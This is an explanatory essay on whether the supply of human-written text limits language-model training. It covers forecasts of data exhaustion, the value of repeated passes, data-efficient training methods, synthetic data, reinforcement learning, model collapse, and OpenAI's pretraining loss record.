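Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, but estimates that every other tokenizer tested would have counted more than 15 trillion for the same text. A difference of that size matters little when demand more than doubles every year.

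### When demand catches up with supply

Let demand start at D₀ and multiply by g every year, while the stock starts at S₀ and multiplies by h. They meet when

D₀·g^t = S₀·h^t

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = ln(S₀/D₀) / ln(g/h)

Suppose demand starts at 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set, and grows 2.5-fold a year, while the stock starts at 300 trillion. If the stock stays fixed, demand has to grow twentyfold to match it, which takes ln 20 / ln 2.5, or about 3.3 years. If the stock grows by 25% a year, the ratio of demand to stock doubles each year (2.5 / 1.25 = 2), so demand catches up in ln 20 / ln 2, or about 4.3 years.

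If the stock grows linearly instead, the equation has no simple solution but is easy to solve numerically. In the linear rows below, the stock gains 7% or 25% of its starting size every year. The last column shows the same cases with a stock ten times as large.

| Growth of the stock | Years until demand catches up, 300 trillion | Years until demand catches up, 3,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 5.8 |
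| Linear, 7% of the starting stock a year | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Exponential, 7% a year | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, 25% of the starting stock a year | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Exponential, 25% a year | 4.3 | 7.6 |

When demand grows this fast, whether the supply grows linearly or exponentially makes little difference to when demand reaches it. If the supply grows at 7% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's combined model from 2022, the two dates are about a week apart for the smaller stock. At 25%, they are about four months apart. A stock ten times larger delays the date by only two and a half to three and a half years.

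IDC's count of the world's data grew by 31% a year from 2018 to 2025. Useful text grows more slowly, but even if it grew that fast, training demand would still catch up with the supply in 4.6 years rather than 3.3.

The shortage would also arrive suddenly. If the stock is fixed and demand grows 2.5-fold a year, a training run needs 16% of the stock two years before demand reaches the supply, 40% one year before, and all of it when demand reaches the supply.

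Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding private text to the indexed web would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

### If demand grows more slowly

Whether supply grows linearly or exponentially matters much more when demand grows slowly. The next table again starts with demand of 15 trillion tokens and a stock of 300 trillion. In the linear column, the stock gains 21 trillion tokens a year, 7% of its starting size.

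| Growth in demand per year | Fixed stock | Linear stock | Exponential stock, 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 7.4 years | 8.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 30% | 11.4 years | 14.0 years | 15.4 years |
| 10% | 31 years | 47 years | 108 years |

If demand grows 10% a year, it reaches an exponentially growing supply 61 years later than a linearly growing one. If demand grew by less than 7% a year, it would never catch up with the exponential supply, though it would eventually overtake the linear one.

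Demand for training data could grow more slowly if computing power does. Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because developers use more chips at once and train for longer. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew only that fast, the best dataset size would grow by a factor of √2.5 a year, or 58%. Demand would then take about 6.5 years to reach a fixed stock of data, twice as long as in the original example.

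Because the largest disclosed datasets have stopped growing, the date also depends on when the calculation starts. Demand that started at Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and grew 2.5-fold a year would reach the stock of 300 trillion in the summer of 2027. Starting a year later from Qwen3's 36 trillion gives the same date. If growth resumed at that rate at the end of 2026 from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, demand would reach the stock in 2029.

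### Epoch AI's dates and why they moved

Epoch AI has published two sets of dates for when training demand will reach the supply. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected demand once by extending the past growth of datasets, and once by forecasting computing power and applying the Chinchilla rule. In 2024 they combined the two methods. The ranges below are 90% intervals for the 2022 projections and an 80% interval for the 2024 projection.

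| Forecast | Text | Demand based on | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality | Past datasets | 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| 2022 | High-quality | Computing power | 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| 2022 | Low-quality | Past datasets | 2032 | 2028–2039 |
| 2022 | Low-quality | Computing power | 2040 | 2034–2048 |
| 2024 | Effective stock | Both | 2028 | 2026–2032 |

The two dates for low-quality text are eight years apart, although both are based on the same stock. The later date comes from assuming that computing power will not keep growing at the unusual pace of the previous decade, so demand grows more slowly. For high-quality text, the two methods give similar dates because the stock was so close to the size of existing datasets that the projections had little time to diverge.

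Villalobos and colleagues were more cautious in 2022 than the dates in their forecast suggest. They called it unrealistic to assume that trends in data use would continue without major gains in efficiency. After polling members of their team, they estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040.

The predicted date for running out of good text moved from 2024 in the first forecast to 2028 in the second. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the change to their larger estimate of the stock, which rose from about 11 trillion to 300 trillion tokens once they counted filtered web pages and repeated passes.

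The size of the shift fits the formula for the crossing date. The supply estimate grew 27-fold. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate used in 2024, that should delay the date by ln 27 / ln 2.4, or about 3.8 years.

The 2024 forecast also depends on overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would support a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOPs, which they expected in 2028. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027, and hundredfold to 2025. The square-root rule gives the same shifts, because fivefold overtraining needs √5 times as much text, or one year's growth in demand, and hundredfold needs ten times as much, or just under three years' growth.

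### Larger models on the same text

Once a training run uses the whole stock, a developer can still lower the loss by making the model larger without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. The gain is limited because more parameters shrink only the middle term of the scaling law, which depends on model size. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.0106, so even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.8278.

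A developer with unlimited text could reach that loss with a compute-optimal run about 56 times as large as the one on 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues, using DeepMind's constants, put the possible gain from undertraining at up to a hundredfold. Computing power grows 56-fold to a hundredfold in two and a half to three years at the recent rate of fivefold a year. A developer limited to 300 trillion tokens would need far more computing power than that to get close to the same loss, and its oversized model would also cost more to run.

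## Reusing text and generating more of it

Besides enlarging the model, a developer who runs out of fresh text can train on the same text again, use a method that gets more out of each pass, or have models write new text. All three take extra computing power.

### What another pass is worth

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how often the text repeated. With the same amount of computation, training on the same text up to four times gave nearly the same loss as training on an equal amount of new text. Repetition continued to bring worthwhile gains until roughly 16 passes, and the gains ended at 40, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

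They described the decline with a formula. If a dataset has U distinct tokens and the model makes R extra passes after the first, the training is worth as much as one pass through D′ fresh tokens:

D′ = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, explain that the formula follows from assuming that each pass through the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The constant R* is about 15 for standard language models, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

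Four passes include three repeats, so D′/U = 1 + 15·(1 − e^(−3/15)) = 3.72. Forty passes include 39 repeats, so D′/U = 1 + 15·(1 − e^(−39/15)) = 14.9.

| Passes | Worth in fresh passes | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.1% |

By this formula, no amount of repetition makes a dataset worth more than 16 times its size. Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already assumes a factor of two to five from repetition. Raising that factor to 16 would multiply the stock by another 3.2 to 8, but with demand growing 2.5-fold a year, this would delay the shortage by only 1.3 to 2.3 years.

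Newer experiments suggest that even this is too optimistic. In the formula, the value of another pass shrinks towards zero but never falls below it, whereas real models eventually get worse with more passes. They overfit, memorising the training text and predicting unseen text less well. Kim, Kotha and colleagues point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that the 2023 team fitted the formula after leaving out most of the runs that overfit.

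Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh in the scaling law and add a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P·R·N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P a constant fitted to the experiments. It grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to the text, because a larger model can memorise more.

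They tested the two formulas by training the models that each one recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and the same computing power. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better.)

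Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by comparing each run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as a pass over fresh text. After that, the value fell much faster than the 2023 formula implies. Under that formula, repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong found that the average falls to half after four or five passes if the model trains on no more than 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

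When the amount of text was fixed, the best number of training passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the amount of text grew in step with the size of the model.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are more pessimistic about repeating text for large models. They keep the form of the 2023 formula but let R* shrink as models grow. For 600 million parameters and 20 distinct tokens per parameter, their fitted constants put R* at about 4, so repetition could make the text worth at most five times its size. For 70 billion parameters, the same constants give 0.57, or at most 1.6 times. Epoch AI's factor of two to five would then be too high for the largest models. But a 70-billion-parameter model is more than a hundred times the size of the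 largest one they trained, and their constants have wide error margins.

For heavily overtrained models, Qin and colleagues find that repeats lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find that they gain value. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to method, since estimating a token's value from a fitted curve turns a tiny error in loss into a large error in value. Their direct measurements are more convincing on this point, but both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

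The arrangement of the repeats also matters. For the same number of repeats, Chai and Xiong got worse results when they replayed one block of text several times in a row or concentrated the repeats on a few documents. So it makes sense for developers to remove duplicate pages and then make several passes through the rest. Whole passes repeat every page equally, whereas with accidental copies one page might appear a thousand times and another only once.

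### Training methods that need less text

A training method's data efficiency here means how many times as much text an ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues looked for the most data-efficient way to train on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. With ordinary settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both eventually increased the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

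Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it back up. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the best one was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the ordinary method. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduces their repetition penalty by about 70%.

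The next gain came from ensembles. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the averaged prediction is better than any single model's. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the ordinary method. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

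Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute. Distillation avoids most of it by training one model on the output of another model or of an ensemble. When a single model with 300 million parameters was trained on a mix of the real text and text from an ensemble of eight models of the same size, it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain of 12.9 for a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens. They save many versions of a model during a long training run, train each version partly on its predecessor's predictions, and combine the versions at the end. Their largest experiment made 960 passes over the data in total. However, they measure the gain against a weaker baseline than Kim and colleagues used, and an ordinary ensemble of eight models already reached a gain of about 10 on the same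 scale.

A standard language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, whereas a diffusion language model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Training hides a new random selection on every pass, so the same sentence gives the model different tokens to predict each time. A sentence of 20 tokens has about a million possible selections (2^20).

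Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard ones on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens, and estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 15 for standard ones. By the 2023 formula, 100 passes over the same text would then be worth one pass over 91 times as much distinct text for a diffusion model, and 16 times as much for a standard one. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well on 0.5 billion distinct tokens as a standard model did on 1.5 billion. The team also trained a programming model with about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of code.

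However, much of diffusion's advantage seems to come from comparing it with badly tuned standard models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) reproduced the gap at the usual weight decay, where a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and a standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, diffusion improved to 3.48 and the standard model to 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the true loss, so this doesn't show that diffusion is worse. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo et al., 2025) found much the same on six benchmarks. After 120 passes through 3 billion tokens, a standard model averaged 46.8%, a diffusion model 48.1%, and a standard model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, 51.3%.

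Random hiding still helps a little when everything else is well tuned. Xu and colleagues added it to standard models that already had strong weight decay, and estimate that it helped as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

| Method | Gain in data efficiency | Largest model (parameters) | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.1 | 1.4 billion | 200 million |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble of five | 3.75 | 1.4 billion each | 200 million |
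| Ensemble of saved versions | 12.9 | 1.8 billion | 100 million |
| Diffusion | over 3 | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Random hiding added to strong weight decay | 1.3 | 1.4 billion | 200–400 million |

These gains can't simply be multiplied, because the methods overlap and the starting points differ. The experiments are also tiny. Kim and colleagues repeated theirs with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, but Llama 3's training set was more than 9,000 times as large.

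At that size, the amount of computing needed becomes a serious obstacle. Their best single model had 140 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule gives for 200 million tokens, and made eight passes over them. The same recipe with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would need a model with 105 trillion parameters and about 7.6 × 10^28 FLOPs, or 150 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Such a run would only double the value of the text, and if computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, it would come about three years after one of Grok 4's size.

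### Rewriting and generating text

Synthetic data is training text that a model produces or rewrites. The simplest method is rewriting, in which a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content as an encyclopedia article, a table or a list of questions and answers. Training a model on the same facts in different words makes memorising any one wording less useful.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web pages up to 32 times and mixed the results with the originals. A model with 300 million parameters trained on this mixture reached a loss of 3.41 on ordinary web text, compared with 3.55 for the best model trained on the originals alone. This improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.48. The factor rose to 1.64 when they joined all the versions of a page into one long document,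 and to 1.80 when they instead inserted generated explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next.

The gain is small for the amount of text generated. The rewritten pages averaged 708 tokens, so 32 versions of each come to 3.7 billion tokens. These helped as much as about 96 million additional tokens of human-written text would have, so each generated token was worth less than 3% of a human-written one.

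Other studies report larger benefits. Qin and colleagues cite one in which rewriting made pretraining about three times as fast, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. But those figures measure savings in computing power, not in human text. In their own experiments, rewriting worked better than repetition only for small models with little text. They predict that rewriting will stop helping at around 7 billion parameters, but their largest model had 600 million, and their rewriter was also small.

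A developer can also ask a model for text that isn't based on any particular page, such as a chapter on photosynthesis for ten-year-olds or a set of algebra problems with solutions. A model that gets the same request many times tends to give similar answers, so the variety has to come from the requests. Combining a thousand topics, ten kinds of reader and five formats gives 50,000 different requests.

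Generated textbooks could be especially useful for subjects people have written little about. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs rather than from the original paper. A newly invented technique has no such literature. AI could write one, with examples in many different settings, at additional cost.

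When a model writes training text, its mistakes can end up in that text. For some subjects, a program can catch them by running code against tests, comparing a numerical answer with the known one, or verifying a proof line by line. The developer generates many attempts and keeps the ones that pass.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, it will solve about 815 of them at least once, since 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.815. Although the model is usually wrong, the solutions kept for training are all correct, so a model trained on them can become better than the one that wrote them.

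The check has to be hard to pass by luck. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the model reasons correctly in 10 of 100 attempts and guesses in the other 90. On average, 45 of the guesses would also pass, so 82% of the 55 solutions kept would have worthless reasoning.

### Where new information comes from

A program that rewrites a page can add only facts about the world that it already contains. In the rewriting experiment, Llama 3.1 had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have reached the smaller model along with the new wording. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain.

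Their 2025 experiments support them. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was clearly better than the old one, even though they used no outside model. The first model had missed patterns in the original text, and the second round of training recovered some of them. Generated text can therefore help without adding information, but only until the model has learned everything there is to learn from the original text.

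New information has to come from outside the model:

- A checker adds whether an answer is right. The amount is small: for a model that succeeds 10% of the time, a verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average.
- An experiment adds a result that nobody knew beforehand, such as whether a compound dissolves or a program runs faster.
- A user adds facts about their own situation, corrections, and a choice between two drafts.
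- An expert adds knowledge that they may never have written down. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples.

A model that grades its own essays adds none of these. Grading can still help if the model identifies good essays more reliably than it writes them, but nothing stops its grading errors from entering the training data.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

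In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores of its own attempts instead of from text to imitate. It attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In one common version, each attempt counts in proportion to

A = r − r̄

where r is its score and r̄ the average score for that task. If two of eight attempts are correct and correct answers score 1, the average is 0.25. The two correct attempts each get +0.75 and become more likely, and the other six get −0.25 and become less likely.

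This needs very little human text. A maths problem of 100 tokens can lead to eight attempts of 5,000 tokens each, or 400 generated tokens for every human one. Nobody has to write a solution if the program can check whether an answer is correct. Board games don't need human-written problems either. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using only the rules to determine who had won.

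Training on right-or-wrong scores takes a lot of computing power. Each score carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. In pretraining, each token of ordinary text carries roughly four bits, based on the 0.85 bits per byte that a good language model needs to encode Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because most of those bits are unpredictable detail, but it explains why developers normally start with pretraining. A model that knew nothing would almost never solve a problem by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from.

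Tasks can also run short. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. As a model improves, the developer needs a steady supply of harder tasks. According to Forethought, companies such as Mechanize build them from real software, for example by asking a model to reproduce an existing program. Such tasks still depend on things experts have made, though they use little of the experts' writing.

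Forethought expects this source to run out once models are better than the best experts, because human work will then be too easy to be worth copying. It argues that progress would slow but not stop, since setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. For example, anyone can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 to get 2,021,027, and then ask for the two factors. The argument is strong for mathematics and programming, where such problems are plentiful, but much weaker for work that is as hard to judge as it is to do.

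Many subjects have no quick way to check an answer. No program can check whether an essay is insightful, whether a historian has correctly explained the causes of a war, or whether a research question is worth years of work. Questions in medicine and business often have a right answer, but finding it may take years and a lot of money. Developers can use ratings from people or other models instead, but training then favours whatever the raters rate highly, including confident mistakes they miss.

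Skills learned on checkable tasks might carry over to these subjects. Forethought thinks this transfer still seems fairly limited, so automating a complicated job could require separate training tasks for most parts of it.

### Model collapse

When models are trained on text that other models generated, errors can build up from one generation to the next, a process called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training each new model on its predecessor's output. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour became much narrower.

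A simple case shows how it happens. Suppose a model learns only the average and the variance of people's heights. (The variance measures how spread out they are.) The first model sees ten real heights. It calculates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own average, which comes out at 90% of the true variance on average, because the sample's average is always a little closer to the sample than the true average is. The second model learns from ten heights that the first one generated, the third from ten that the second one generated, and so on. With samples of n heights, the expected variance after g models is

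σ²·(1 − 1/n)^g

where σ² is the true variance. After 20 models, only 12% of it is left. The last models generate people who are all nearly the same height.

Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 instead of n, which gives the right variance on average but doesn't prevent this. The estimates still vary at random, and each model's error carries over to the next. In a typical chain with samples of ten, the variance falls by about 11% per generation.

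Larger samples slow the process down. With a million heights per generation, the variance would take almost 700,000 generations to halve. Rare items disappear much sooner. If a word occurs on average once in a million words and a model generates a million words, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears, in which case the next model cannot learn it.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two sources of error besides random sampling: a model may be too simple to represent the real data, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Larger samples don't remove either error.

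### Adding generated text instead of replacing human text

In practice, developers keep old data, but the heights example assumes that they discard it at every generation. If each model instead learns from the ten real heights plus everything that earlier models generated, the g-th model loses only a fraction 1/(n·g²) of the variance, so the total loss has a limit.

| Models | Variance left, data replaced | Variance left, data added | Real share of the added-up data |
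|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 85% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 85% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 85% | 2% |

On average, the variance never falls below 84% of its true value, even though real heights eventually make up a tiny share of the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply to the collapse results in 2024. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in the bell-curve case if generated data fully replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

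A model can avoid collapse without improving. In the table, fifty models' worth of data gives a slightly worse estimate than the ten real heights did. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that accumulating generated data can't improve performance from one generation to the next. That result applies to data nobody has checked or selected, since a checker adds information that the heights example lacks.

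Some theoretical results are more pessimistic about mixtures. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Taking an average shows why this is possible. Suppose 0.1% of n measurements come from a faulty instrument that reads one unit too high, and the random error of each measurement has a variance of 1. The expected squared error of the average is about

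1/n + 0.001²

With a thousand measurements, the faulty instrument makes almost no difference. Beyond a million, it causes most of the error, and adding more data with the same mixture hardly helps. The real measurements are still informative, but the mixture limits accuracy.

The limit depends on how the training uses the data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of barrier when a simple statistical model is trained on a mix of real and synthetic data, and shows that training in two stages avoids it. This may not carry over to large language models, which are far more complicated.

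Researchers also mean different things by collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 human pages and generates 1,000 more. If a model trained on all 2,000 does better than one trained on the 1,000 human pages alone, but worse than one trained on 2,000 human pages, that could count as collapse under this definition. The developer would still be right to use the generated pages, because they improve the model and no more human pages are available.

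By that practical standard, mixing generated text with human text has worked in the experiments with real language models. In both of Kim and colleagues' studies, the mixture did better than human text alone. Forethought notes that purely synthetic training data often does worse than such mixtures. Kim and colleagues, however, knew which text was generated and adjusted its share to get the lowest loss.

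Developers have less control over text from the open web, because detectors often miss AI text. Web snapshots from before 2022 avoid this problem but don't cover later events, inventions and slang, so for those developers have to find pages that people wrote.

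## Whether the limit on text has slowed AI progress

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference of AI researchers that computing power was growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He predicted that pretraining, as researchers knew it, would end. People often call this expected limit the data wall. The idea is that models will improve more slowly because they have already been trained on most of the text worth using.

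### The data-wall argument

The full argument combines premises about text with premises about the world. Three concern text:

- Each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much text.
- Developers have already trained on a large part of what people have written.
- Recording more of everyday life would add little, because people have already put most of what they know into books and web pages.

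Three more concern experiments:

- A model that has learned what people know can go further only by discovering something new.
- Someone has to test new ideas in the world, and that takes time however fast a model thinks.
- Simulations can't replace those tests outside games and similar closed systems, because a simulation contains only what its designers already knew.

The conclusion is that AI will follow a logistic curve and flatten out somewhere near the limit of human knowledge.

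The scaling law supports the premise that adding data brings diminishing returns. With the corrected constants, increasing the training data from 15 trillion to 150 trillion tokens shrinks the data term by 57%, but lowers the loss by only 0.018. The premise that developers have used most of the text is plausible for good public web pages, but not for private messages or unscanned books.

Even if all three premises about text are true, AI progress doesn't have to slow, because the amount of text a model needs isn't fixed. Forethought points out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, so more efficient ways of learning must exist. The premises about experiments are strong for medicine, where a trial can take years, but weak for mathematics and programming, where a computer can test an idea in seconds.

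### The pause in pretraining

Around the time of Sutskever's talk, headlines said that scaling was dead. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5, the first such drop for a new GPT generation.

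Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes that, according to most reports, the problem was a shortage of reasonably good text. But the public evidence fitted another explanation equally well, which is that more text of that quality might not have helped much. A second internet's worth of text would have solved the problem only if the shortage was the cause.

A shortage of chips may also explain the pause. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOPs to continue the GPT trend. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of that size would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to answer users and run experiments, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into better performance. So OpenAI could have had good reasons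 to postpone a larger pretraining run even with unlimited text.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. It measured them on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. The last column converts each loss to the probability the model typically gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

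| Model | Released | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | | 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI expects further new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint, b:

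L(t) = L(b) − 0.022·(t − b) before the breakpoint

L(t) = L(b) − 0.156·(t − b) after it

Here t is the date in years. The breakpoint falls in February 2026, and the loss has been falling 7.1 times as fast since then. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes just under one at the later rate. The fit leaves out an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

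The earlier slope is an average over a very uneven period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 by this measure, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

After those flat years, the loss fell steeply in 2026, even though people were still writing at about the same rate as before. Either something other than a lack of text had held OpenAI back, or OpenAI found a way around the shortage.

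### What the loss record can't show

The record has only one number for each model, which isn't enough to separate the effects of text, computing power and better methods. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI automating some of the work. It doesn't say whether the newer models also trained on more or different text.

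gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model nicknamed Spud then put two years of research into use at once, around March 2026, and OpenAI followed it with larger runs on computing power it had already built up. On this account, the steep line shows a company catching up, and its slope says little about future progress.

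The scaling law allows a rough check of that explanation. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the avoidable loss. With the corrected exponents, halving both the data term and the model-size term takes 6.7 times as much text and 7.3 times as many parameters, and so about 49 times as much computing power.

| Assumed lowest possible loss | Text needed | Computing power needed | Years at fivefold growth |
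|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 times | 5 times | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.7 times | 49 times | 2.4 |
| 0.65 | 10.5 times | 125 times | 3.0 |

GPT-4 came out about three years before the loss began to fall steeply. Ordinary growth in computing power over that time could therefore account for most or all of the improvement, which fits gw's explanation. But the exponents come from models trained and tested mostly on web text, so they may not apply to code.

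The measurement itself may also be unreliable. The test set is small, and according to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Thezvi thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so a better model could have had the same loss per token as its predecessor. This might have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the drop in 2026.

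A test by Microsoft makes a pure artefact less likely. Its base model, MAI-2, had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Code is also a special case, because developers can generate programs and test them automatically. A lower loss on code therefore doesn't show that models have improved as much at predicting history books or legal advice.

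### Better models at the same loss

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limiting AI development. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models.

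| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with much more reinforcement learning. They scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and also above GPT-4.5, which had a lower one. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet similarly went from 130 to 133 to 140 while their loss hardly changed.

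Overall progress sped up during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete also began rising 40% faster that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

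Reinforcement learning uses little human text, so a shortage of text could hold back pretraining without slowing AI as a whole. The shortage may still have had some effect. Forethought thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, and that new techniques made up for the loss. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened with more text.

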